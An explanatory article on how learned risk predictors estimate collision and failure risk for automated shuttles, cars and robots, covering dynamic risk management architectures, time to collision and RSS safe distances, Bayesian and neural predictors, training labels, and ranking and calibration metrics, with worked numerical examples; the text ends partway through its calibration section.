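# Learned Risk Predictors in Dynamic Risk Management: How They Work and When They Can Be Relied Upon

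## How a system manages risk while it runs

Dynamic risk management is an approach to safety engineering in which a system estimates its risk while it operates and adjusts its behaviour to keep that risk acceptable. Engineers use it, or propose to use it, in automated vehicles, warehouse robots and services that monitor hospital patients. Traditionally, engineers would work out in advance the worst situation a system could meet and have it always behave as though it were in that situation.

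The running estimate increasingly comes, at least in part, from a learned risk predictor, which is a model fitted to data. It estimates, while the system operates, how likely a harmful event or a failure is. Some of a predictor's mistakes can hurt people whom a worst-case rule would have protected, so it is important to know when relying on one is justified.

### A shuttle at a crossing

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, worked with the Japanese company Hitachi on how fast an automated shuttle bus may approach a pedestrian crossing when somebody is standing on the kerb. The shuttle's initial safety settings allowed for pedestrians who might suddenly move about as fast as an Olympic gold-medal sprinter. If the shuttle needed three seconds to stop (an illustrative figure), a sprinter at 10 metres per second would cover 30 metres in that time, while someone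 walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 4.5. Under the sprinter assumption, the shuttle would have to brake for anyone within 30 metres of its path, and would hardly move beside a busy pavement. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Management for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project description from a robotics group in Kaiserslautern that also works with a shuttle bus, calls the result "unacceptable availability".

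Fraunhofer IESE's engineers modelled how a human driver assesses a pedestrian, and let a shuttle's safety settings change with the situation. In simulation, and in tests with a real vehicle in a closed area on a Hitachi site, the shuttle no longer had to wait every time it met a pedestrian at a crossing. For a related project on warehouse robots, Fraunhofer IESE predicted a 20% cut in movement time. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, but these are the developer's own accounts, and a closed test area is less demanding than a street.

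The drawback is that the second shuttle is faster because it relies on a guess about what the pedestrian will do. If the pedestrian suddenly runs into the road, the shuttle will be closer and moving faster than the worst-case setting would have allowed. The shuttle that assumes the worst case stays safe however wrong such a guess is.

### Probability and severity

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. A one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting someone at 50 kilometres per hour is therefore a much greater risk than the same chance of bumping them at walking pace. The same family of standards defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

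Many predictors supply only the probability. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical target, the chance of a collision in the near future given what the vehicle currently observes. This target leaves out severity, so another part of the system has to add it, for example from the vehicle's speed.

A system can also act on a risk score that is not a probability. Jan and Berns, in *Adaptive Interaction Field Framework for Risk-Aware Navigation of Driverless Minibus*, draw an ellipse around each pedestrian on a grid map and fill it with values for how unaware of the vehicle the person seems to be (for example, because they are on the phone or walking ahead with their back to it). They draw a second field around the minibus, longer in front than at the sides, and add up the grid values where the two overlap. A larger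 sum means more danger, and thresholds on it determine whether the minibus only signals its presence, addresses the pedestrian or takes emergency measures.

### The loop

Managing risk during operation grew out of research on systems that reconfigure themselves. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018) proposed monitoring a system and running safety models alongside it, with a single car as the example. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argued that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost under strict worst-case assumptions, so a system should work from the risk in its actual context. In 2020, Reich and Trapp presented SINADRA, a framework for building the risk monitor as a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables connected by conditional probabilities. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024),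 in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, combined these elements in one architecture for machines whose software acts on the physical world.

Their architecture runs as a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and action, and every step uses a shared store of models. In the shuttle, monitoring would gather data on the surroundings from sensors and other connected systems, as well as data on the shuttle's own condition, such as whether a lens is dirty.

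Dynamic risk assessment is the part of the analysis that covers the system's surroundings, and it rates how dangerous the present situation is. Engineers have to decide which features to observe (the pedestrian's position, the light, the road layout), how to project them a few seconds ahead, and how to rate the danger in the projected scene. A learned risk predictor can select the features, project them, or rate the danger, or it can do all three in a single step.

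Dynamic capability assessment runs at the same time and covers the system itself. It checks how well the system can currently sense its surroundings, steer and brake, and whether it is still inside its operating domain, the road, weather and light conditions it was designed for. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a round baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know how dependable each customer's tractor will be, so each machine carries a certificate of conditional guarantees, roughly "if these conditions hold, this function meets that safety requirement". During operation, the machines evaluate the certificates from the bottom of the chain upwards, and the baling application can then set its maximum speed to match the guarantees it gets.

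The planning step, called dynamic risk control, combines the assessments. A fault that would force a stop in a crowd may be tolerable on an empty road, so the system can keep operating where a worst-case design would have stopped it. When risk is too high, the system might slow down, keep a wider margin, or switch to the fallback, a simpler behaviour that replaces normal operation, such as braking to a stop.

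The nominal function does the driving. It has its own safety rules, whose settings the risk management layer can tighten or relax. Both the nominal function and the risk management layer depend on the same perception of the outside world, so if the cameras miss a child, the child is missing from both the driving plan and the risk estimate. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) lists this dependence among the unsolved problems.

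The idea has not spread far. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) found that self-adaptive systems still rarely take estimated risk into account when they make decisions. Schneider and colleagues call their scheme a vision whose parts are only beginning to be integrated. In 2023 Rasmus Adler, one of Schneider's three co-authors, told Fraunhofer that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts, but that it still needed work for complex traffic.

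### Rules from physics, and what they leave out

Engineers had ways of rating danger on the road long before they had learned predictors. The best known is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, applies this formula to cars in the same lane. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind another travelling at 10, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the time to collision is 4 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), which deals with conflicts at intersections, reports that analysts often treat values around 1.5 to 2 seconds as critical and values above 3 as lower risk, which would include the 4 seconds in this example.

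The figure holds only if both cars keep moving as they are. If the front car brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 6.25 metres, and if the driver behind does not react, the cars collide after 1.75 seconds. This danger existed before the front car braked, but the formula has no term for possible braking. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, there is no closing speed and therefore no time to collision, even when the second car is a metre behind the first.

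Responsibility-Sensitive Safety deals with exactly this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to formalise the legal duty of reasonable care. They start from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. From the first rule they derive a minimum safe distance behind a car going the same way:

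d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here u is the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it accelerates at a, its maximum acceleration. The third is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at b, the minimum rate required of it. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance when it brakes at B, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of one second, and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 56.5 metres. Once the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front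 car never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

The proof depends on that proviso. A higher B makes the proof cover more of what real drivers do, but it also increases the distance. At the extreme, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in this example means keeping 81.5 metres away, and traffic can no longer flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, which are fixed before the journey whoever sets them. Schneider and colleagues object that human drivers routinely follow more closely than such distances allow, so a car that keeps to them may drive more timidly than is useful or even safe.

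A rule like this can also permit too much risk. Wolf describes a vehicle following another at a correct safe distance. The car ahead reaches a broken-down truck and, instead of braking, swerves into the next lane at the last moment. With the numbers above, the follower is now roughly 60 metres from a stationary obstacle and needs 81.5 metres to stop at the assumed braking rate. A human driver might have seen the truck beyond the car, or traffic further ahead changing lanes, and slowed early. An extra rule could cover this case, but Wolf argues that no list of rules is ever complete because new circumstances keep turning up.

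Above all, the rules leave out how road users respond to one another. This is Schneider and colleagues' main criticism of both measures, and *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) cites a systematic review that identified pedestrian–vehicle interaction as an important part of predicting motion in mixed traffic. A learned predictor can, in principle, pick up such patterns from examples without anyone having to write them down, but it needs those examples. Time to collision needs no training data, takes almost no computation, and can be checked by hand.

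### Reading a risk score

Engineers turn a score into a warning by choosing a threshold, and the system raises an alarm whenever the score reaches it. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that get no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that get one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. No threshold eliminates both unless every dangerous case scores higher than every harmless one.

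When danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 20 of 1,000 encounters at crossings are dangerous, and a threshold has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 10% each, the system catches 18 of the 20 but also raises 98 false alarms. About five in six of its alarms are therefore false.

Li and colleagues used this kind of test to compare a learned score with hand-made ones on recordings from 100 instrumented cars. Across thresholds that caught at least 90% of the dangerous sequences, the learned score had an average false-alarm rate of about 3%, compared with about 20% for a two-dimensional version of time to collision and about 16% for the best of the other hand-made measures. The gap is large, but the comparison used only 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences. The researchers also excluded sequences with more than mild braking from the safe group, which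 removed many of the harmless moments most likely to set off a false alarm.

A good result here shows that the score ranks well, meaning that dangerous cases tend to score higher than harmless ones. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is a separate property: a score is calibrated if, among all the cases where it reads 10%, harm follows in about 10%. Halving every score from a calibrated predictor leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every score wrong by a factor of two. Li and colleagues trained their score mainly to put cases in the right order, and anchored the top of its scale by assigning a fixed value to the moments around impact. They did not try to estimate the collision probability itself, reasoning that a warning system doesn't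 need the exact figure. A planner that weighs a likely scrape against an unlikely death does need a true probability, because it multiplies that number by the severity of the harm.

### Three questions inside "can it be trusted?"

People who ask whether a predictor can be trusted usually treat several questions as one. One of these is whether the score is accurate in ranking, calibration or both under the conditions where the system will use it.

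It also matters whether engineers know how large the predictor's error is. They can design around a mediocre predictor if its miss rate of 10% is well measured, but not around a better one that did well in a single dry-weather trial and is then used in the rain, where its error is unknown. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well safety-relevant learned components perform, runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint has been violated but give no quantified confidence in the probability of failure. This makes a system less useful as well as less safe. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) identifies precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in how useful such a system can be. Engineers who don't know the error have to assume the worst case, so the shuttle goes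 back to waiting at the kerb.

Testing the predictor alone cannot show whether the system stays safe when the risk score is wrong. In earlier work, Jan and Berns fitted their minibus with hardwired emergency braking that acts without waiting for the graded risk score. Schneider and colleagues likewise make a simple last layer of protection responsible for safety and leave learned risk prediction to the layers outside it. Such a layer can compensate for a missed hazard only if it can still act in time, and it does little about false alarms. A shuttle that brakes hard for a pedestrian who was not going to cross can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

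## How a risk score is learned

A learned risk predictor takes measurements of a situation and returns a number, the risk score. To train one, engineers collect examples that pair measurements with a label, the value the predictor should return. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels. In some designs, the algorithm learns nearly all of the calculation that turns measurements into a score. In others, engineers write most of the model themselves and use data only to set its numerical values.

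### Models that engineers partly build by hand

Engineers who build a Bayesian network, as in Reich and Trapp's SINADRA, specify which variables they believe influence which others. SINADRA's variables include the features of a situation that affect risk. Schneider and colleagues report that SINADRA's developers can use machine learning to build the part that predicts how the situation will develop.

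A small network for the shuttle at the crossing, with invented numbers, shows how such a model turns an observation into a score. Suppose one pedestrian in five is distracted. A distracted pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle 10% of the time, and an attentive one 2% of the time. Before the shuttle has any information about a particular pedestrian, the chance that they will step out is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 3.6%.

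The camera software now reports that the pedestrian is looking away. It does so for 90% of distracted pedestrians and 20% of attentive ones, so the chance that this pedestrian is distracted is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 53%. The chance that the pedestrian steps into the road rises to 0.53 × 0.10 + 0.47 × 0.02, or about 6.2%. If such a step leads to a collision 10% of the time on a dry road and 30% on a wet one, the risk score is 0.6% on a dry road and 1.9% on a wet one. If the software had reported that the pedestrian was facing the shuttle, the dry-road score would have been 0.2%.

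An engineer can trace the 1.9% back through each step and dispute any number along the way. If the camera fails, the network still produces an estimate, because it can fall back on the 3.6%. However, a cause left out of the network has no effect on the score. A child chasing a ball, for example, gets the same score as any other pedestrian unless someone has added a variable for it.

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, started from a bow-tie diagram, a drawing that safety engineers use to trace how a common event can grow into an accident and which barriers might stop it. Their main example is a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car meets two kinds of threat, pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in its path. The barrier against both is the neural network that drives the car, which should notice the obstruction and slow down. If it fails, the car approaches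 the obstruction too fast, and only a radar-based emergency brake can still prevent a collision. This gives a simple equation:

collision rate = [R₁(1 − p₁) + R₂(1 − p₂)] × (1 − p₃)

R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the car meets pedestrians and vehicles, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the driving network handles each correctly, and p₃ is the probability that the emergency brake works. Suppose the car meets one pedestrian a minute and one vehicle every two minutes, the driving network handles both correctly 90% of the time, and the brake works 80% of the time. The collision rate is then 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.03 a minute. If a blurred lens lowers p₁ and p₂ to 0.6 and heavy rain lowers p₃ to 0.5, the rate rises tenfold to 0.3 a minute. The chance of at least one collision in the next minute is 1 − e^(−0.3), about 26%.

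Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities from simulation. To measure how often the driving network copes with a vehicle ahead, they ran 300 scenarios, each with one vehicle ahead and no other threat, under varying weather and camera faults. For a yes-or-no condition such as a blurred left camera, they counted the n scenes in which it was present and the k of those in which the car ended up going too fast, then set the probability of success to 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). Nine failures in 40 scenes would give 76%. The added 1 and 2 prevent a condition seen in only a few scenes from getting a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They then combined the estimates for seven inputs (six detectors for blurred or covered cameras and one monitor for unfamiliar images), treating the inputs as independent.

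In 608 further simulated scenes, the changing estimate fitted the number of collisions better than a constant rate did. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed outcomes, was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the constant rate. This means the changing estimate made the outcome of a typical scene about 5% more probable. The gain is modest, although Hartsell and colleagues had given the constant rate an advantage by calculating it from the collisions that actually happened. The changing estimate was also too high in the most dangerous scenes. Calculating it takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthen each cycle of the car's software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, which is a long time for a vehicle in traffic.

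Multiplying the failure probabilities also assumes that the barriers fail independently, given the conditions the model accounts for. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that shared causes make redundant components less effective. If the driving network and the emergency brake each fail one time in ten, the equation predicts that one threat in a hundred gets through. But if both always fail in fog and never otherwise, and the model has no variable for fog, one threat in ten actually gets through.

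### Networks trained on images and sensor readings

A neural network can learn to score risk without anyone drawing the causes by hand. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (Feth, Akram and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to judge the risk of a driving scene from a forward-facing stereo camera. The training data combined recorded images, disparity maps (which show how far away things are, using the shift between the left and right pictures) and a risk metric for each scene. Engineers traditionally calculate such metrics from radar or from lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, so the paper proposes the camera network as an additional channel that works differently. The camera can keep working when the radar fails, but because the network learned to reproduce the metric, it will tend to repeat the metric's errors.

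Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024), in *LADRI*, objected that image-based models of this kind relied mainly on distance and velocity and overlooked other driving dynamics. Their design takes readings from radar, lidar, ultrasonic sensors, the wheels, the engine and the pedals. It uses these to estimate features such as traffic density and road condition, and a neural network then rates how severe the harm could be and how controllable the situation is. They tested the design in simulations of unintended acceleration behind another car and unintended braking in front of one. The risk indicator rose in both, as it should, but they report no accuracy figures, so the experiment shows little more than that the design can run.

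Research on accident anticipation has more data behind it. Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, trained a network on dashcam footage, about half a second at a time. They started from a large video model that had already learned from other footage, retrained its last four layers and added small output networks. One output learns whether a clip falls within the last two seconds before a crash. Another learns to rank clips from the same video by how close they are to the crash. A further output learns a risk level that is zero until two seconds before the crash and then follows a curve:

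risk level = (1 − e^(−3τ)) / (1 − e^(−3))

Here τ runs from 0 at the start of those two seconds to 1 at the crash. The label is therefore 0.56 at one and a half seconds before the crash, 0.82 at one second and 0.94 at half a second. The researchers chose the two seconds from statistics of the training data. They also chose the 3, which sets how steeply the curve rises.

The network was tested on two collections of accident videos. The larger has 8,959 training videos and 800 test videos, and scores on it count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. A perfect score is 1. The network scored 0.89 at the moment of the crash, 0.78 half a second before it, 0.47 at one second and 0.20 at one and a half. Its average over the three times before the crash was 0.48, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier method, and its warnings came about a quarter of a second sooner. The steep drop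 in score matters more for safety than the improvement over earlier methods. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs almost two seconds to stop, and that long before a crash the network can hardly distinguish dangerous footage from ordinary footage. A later warning can still make the impact less severe.

### Forecasts and simulated futures

A predictor can also forecast a quantity that engineers already use to define safety. Sharifi (2024) did this in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a centreline and for a simulated car. One of the safety requirements limits the cross-track error, the vehicle's distance from its intended line. The predictor receives recent values of the safety quantity and information about the operating context, and predicts a distribution for the values that follow.

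Suppose the limit is 2 metres, and the forecast for three seconds from now has a median of 1.2 metres and a 95th percentile of 2.3 metres. A monitor that compares the 95th percentile with the limit raises an alarm, while one that uses the median does not. Choosing a higher percentile therefore reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. The forecast also shows when the vehicle is likely to cross the limit, and so how much time the system has to react. Of the forecasting models that Sharifi compared, the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the best at predicting imminent violations.

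This approach doesn't need accidents to learn from, because every second of operation supplies a new value of the cross-track error. It also works without access to the internals of the component it monitors. Sharifi points out that a company often lacks this access when it buys the component from a supplier.

*Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems* (Allen, Xiao and Rus, 2023) obtained its labels by simulating many possible futures. The researchers placed a vehicle among random obstacles and tried 32 random combinations of steering and acceleration for two seconds each. From the end of every path without a collision, they tried another 32. This produced up to 1,024 branching paths over four seconds, and the label for the starting position is the share of them that end in a collision. A small neural network then learned to predict this share from what the vehicle's sensors can measure,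 including the distance to obstacles in 12 directions. For a simulated car, the researchers used about 35,000 such positions from 274 obstacle layouts, and the network's predictions on new layouts were off by 0.037 on average.

Allen and colleagues then had the network supervise a reckless driver who steered towards a goal and ignored obstacles. Whenever the score rose above 0.85, the supervising system took over and braked and turned as hard as possible. In 2,048 trials, the collision rate fell from 55% without supervision to 30%. It was 35% with a control barrier function, which calculates safe steering and braking from an exact description of the obstacles. That method took about 53 milliseconds for each decision, against 2.4 for the learned score, and the simulated car kept moving during the calculation. The 5-point gap between the two methods is no larger than the spread reported for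 each figure. A system that braked all the time still had collisions in 9% of trials, because some trials started in positions where a collision was unavoidable.

The car reached its goal in 45% of trials with supervision based on the learned score and 44% without it. Most of the trials that no longer ended in a collision ended with the car standing still until time ran out.

### Reading a robot's internal state

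Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. These may contain signs that a task is going wrong before any problem is visible on camera. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to detect these signs.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a probe that takes the hidden states from the robot model's final layer, just before the model turns them into a movement, and combines them into one list of numbers per time step. A network of only one or two layers then converts this list into a failure score. One version scores each step separately and accumulates the results, while another keeps a memory of earlier steps. The probe is small to reduce the risk that it memorises its training tasks and to improve its chances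 of working on new ones.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) argued in *REAP* that a monitor should also consider what the robot is about to do. A gripper just above a cup may look fine even though its next planned movement would knock the cup over. Their detector compresses the current camera images into a short summary and turns this into a risk score. A predictor uses the same summary and the next few planned movements to estimate what the summary will be after those movements. The detector's unchanged scoring step then converts the predicted summary into a future risk score. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using successful runs kept out of training.

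The comparison used a measure that rewards early alarms in failed runs and silence in successful ones. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that either never raises an alarm or raises one at the start of every run scores 0.5. On ten simulated tasks with a robot model called OpenVLA, the full system scored 0.701, compared with 0.622 for the better version of SAFE's probe. On a real robot, the system scored higher than the probe on stacking plates and picking up cubes but slightly lower on folding cloth (0.603 against 0.624).

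It is less certain how much of this comes from the planned movements. When Liu and colleagues retrained the predictor with every planned movement set to zero, its score fell from 0.683 to 0.520, hardly better than no monitor. But the fall must have come partly from poor training, because the retrained predictor still received the detector's summary, and the detector alone reaches 0.671 without any information about movements. The difference between 0.671 and 0.683 is more informative, and it is smaller than the detector's variation between training runs. Combining both parts brought a somewhat larger gain, and the combination beat each part alone in all four simulated settings tested.

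Similar designs exist for systems built on large language models. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes PlugGuard, a small add-on that reads a language model's hidden states as the model writes and looks for signs of risk at every token, the word or word fragment produced at each step. The paper also describes a method that treats monitoring as a sequence of decisions and raises an alarm once a stream of safety signals shows that the risk has passed a threshold. It defines risk as expected harm, which depends on both severity and probability. Most such monitors produce scores that measure something much narrower. Even the framework proposed in *CENTRY* never observes the harm or its probability directly, but infers hidden risk levels for the data, the hardware and the model from the system's behaviour.

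### What the labels stand for

Collisions are so rare that researchers almost always train risk predictors on a substitute for collision data. Li and colleagues point out that the output of such a measure depends mainly on the assumptions behind the substitute. Nothing guarantees that the score follows the actual frequency of collisions.

Near misses are the closest substitute, and far more common than collisions. But the ratio between the two varies from place to place. Suppose drivers at a roundabout have 100 near misses for every collision, while at a blind bend, where they have little time to react, they have 10. If each place has one collision a year, a score learned from near misses will rate the roundabout as ten times more dangerous. In a near miss, moreover, somebody usually reacted in time. The recording contains hard braking or swerving, and a model may learn to recognise the reaction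 instead of the danger that came before it. (Warnings distort labels in a related way, because harm that a warning prevents never enters the record.)

The label can also come from a formula, such as the risk metric that Feth and colleagues used. Any risk the formula leaves out will also be missing from the model's scores. For example, a network trained to reproduce time to collision would learn to treat tailgating at the same speed as the car ahead as harmless. Other researchers use no danger labels. They model ordinary traffic and rate unusual moments as risky. This goes wrong where dangerous behaviour is common. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, close following gets a low score, while a lone cyclist on the same road may get a high one.

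Simulated crashes are cheap and harm no one, but they depend on how programmers built the simulator. In Hartsell and colleagues' experiment, the emergency brake became less reliable in heavier rain because the simulated radar got noisier. A real radar may behave differently, which would make the learned probability wrong. The simulated car also crashed about 0.8 times a minute. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a finished product would fail only in rare combinations of bad conditions, which random sampling of scenes would seldom produce.

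Videos of real accidents avoid this problem, but a score learned from them still mixes how likely a crash is with how soon it would come, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Imagine ten videos in which a van pulls out in front of a car. In one, the vehicles collide a second and a half later, so Hicsonmez and colleagues' curve gives the moment a label of 0.56. In the other nine, the van gets through and the label is 0. If a model can't tell these moments apart and learns their average, it will output about 0.06, which is also roughly what it would output for a 7% chance of a crash in one second. The average also depends on the share of collected videos that contain accidents. In the Nexar collection, which Hicsonmez and colleagues also used, that share is half, far higher than on any road.

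Researchers can also train a predictor on people's ratings of how dangerous a situation looks. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed videos of 105 scripted motorway events to 2,164 online participants, who rated the most dangerous moment in each short clip. The researchers used the 141,628 ratings to reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell during each event. They took the timing from the scripted manoeuvres and the typical shape of the curve from a driving-simulator study in which people had rated risk continuously. They then trained a neural network to predict the reconstructed curve from the vehicles' motion. In nine simulator events they had set aside, the reconstruction differed from the continuous ratings by an average of 0.29 on a ten-point scale. However, all nine involved a merging vehicle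 braking hard, whereas the online study covered four kinds of event.

He and colleagues describe perceived risk as a user's assessment, not a physical quantity. People can be frightened when a lorry passes close by at a steady speed, and can feel safe in a car whose brakes are about to fail. The network's predictions also depended more on signs of conflict with another vehicle while perceived risk was rising, and more on signs of stable driving as it fell. Such a score could help a shuttle avoid alarming its passengers, but it can't replace an estimate of how likely they are to be hurt.

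For robots, the usual label is whether the task failed, which is different from whether anyone was harmed. A robot can drop a sponge without hurting anyone, or trap somebody's fingers while stacking plates correctly. Liu and colleagues label every moment of a successful run 0. In a failed run, the label rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the trouble began. An unrecoverable mistake a tenth of the way through therefore gets a label of only 0.1. If the mistake comes near the end, the label may already have reached 0.8 while the run was still going well. A model can thus lower its training error partly by learning how far a run has progressed, which has little to do with risk.

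### The current plan and the alternatives

A risk score also depends on what the system does next. Suppose a vehicle has a 30% chance of a collision if it carries on, 10% if it swerves and 2% if it brakes. A predictor of the risk under the current plan should return 30%. A predictor whose labels come from random choices among these options should return their average, 14%. Neither number shows that braking would help. If a lorry were close behind, braking might carry a 35% risk, and a system that brakes whenever the first predictor's score exceeds 20% would increase the risk. The unintended braking in Patel and Liggesmeyer's simulation, with another car following, is one such case. To decide whether to switch to a fallback, a system also needs an estimate of the fallback's risk.

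Allen and colleagues' score averages over random manoeuvres, so it measures how easy it is to hit something by accident from a given position. It will be too low for a driver heading straight for the only post in an open field, because most random manoeuvres would miss the post, and too high for a driver who is approaching a wall and about to brake gently. Underestimating the risk is the more worrying error when the driver ignores obstacles, as in their experiment, because the supervising system may take over too late.

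Liu and colleagues' predictor is better suited to making decisions, because the robot can score a planned movement before making it. But its training data contain only movements that the robot model selected. An emergency stop may be quite unlike any of them, in which case the predictor would have little basis for estimating its risk.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues replaced the planned movements with ones from another run of the same task. The monitoring score fell from 0.683 to 0.618, and the error in the predicted summary rose by about 7%. This shows that the predictor uses the movements it receives. However, they measured the error against what had happened after the original movements, since nobody had carried out the substituted ones. To test whether the predictor can predict the result of a different action, they would have to return the robot to the same state and have it perform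 that action. This is easy in a simulator, where Allen and colleagues did it thousands of times with their branching paths. On a real robot it is slow, and it would be unacceptable if the result being tested were a collision with a pedestrian.

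## Whether the score ranks danger and states true probabilities

Engineers test a risk predictor by running it on cases kept out of training and comparing its scores with what happened next. They can measure how well the scores rank the cases by danger and how well they are calibrated. A predictor can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and a careless test can overstate either result.

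### Measuring ranking

The AUROC compares every dangerous case with every harmless one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the dangerous case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two dangerous encounters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a dangerous encounter with a harmless one, and only one pair is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

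The AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a working system uses only one. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a robot failure detector with an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,772 runs, 135 of which failed. With the threshold at 0.99, the detector caught 80% of the failures at a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, so it missed 27 failures and raised about 53 false alarms. With the threshold at 0.9, it caught 96% at a false-alarm rate of 6.1%, so it missed about 5 and raised about 161 false alarms. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a needless stop, and the AUROC does not measure that.

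### When danger is rare

About one run in twenty failed in that test, but danger is far rarer on the road. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 driving windows (short stretches of driving, each scored once) are dangerous, and that a predictor catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous windows but also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

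The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common danger is. With the rates in this example, a predictor that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" has an AUROC of 0.945 whether danger occurs in half of all windows or in one out of ten thousand.

A predictor can also have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases that matter most. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports an early experiment with a scorer trained on 119,857 frames of simulated driving. The scorer used the positions of detected road users to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision within two seconds. Its AUROC on new frames was also 0.945. But in 19 simulated collisions in which a pedestrian stepped into the car's lane, it flagged the planned path one to two seconds before impact in only 1. Adding the road users' speeds raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.958, but with those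 speeds and detections from a roadside sensor unit, the scorer flagged the path in 9 of the 19. Pedestrians who suddenly step out presumably appear in too few frames to affect the AUROC much.

Accuracy, the share of cases a predictor gets right, is even less informative. In the example with 100,000 windows, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a paper on extracting data from police crash reports, makes the general point that if the permitted error rate is at or above the base rate (the share of cases that are positive), a screener that marks every case negative will pass.

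The rarity of danger also affects whether the score can be read as a probability. Dangerous examples are scarce, so researchers often train on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless ones. In such a set, 90 of every 91 alarms from the predictor above would be correct, and a model fitted to it would learn to output about 0.99 for these cases. On the road, only 0.9% of the same alarms are correct. The model still ranks cases as well as before, but the probability it outputs for these cases is more than a hundred times too high.

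### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers sort cases into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with how often harm followed. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total, p_b is the average score in the bin and f_b is the share of its cases in which harm followed. If 800 cases have an average score of 2% and harm follows in 1%, while 200 have an average score of 40% and harm follows in 30%, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.028.

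The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. If all the cases in a bin have the same score, the Brier score splits into three parts, where f is the base rate:

Brier score = Σ (n_b / n)(p_b − f_b)² − Σ (n_b / n)(f_b − f)² + f(1 − f)

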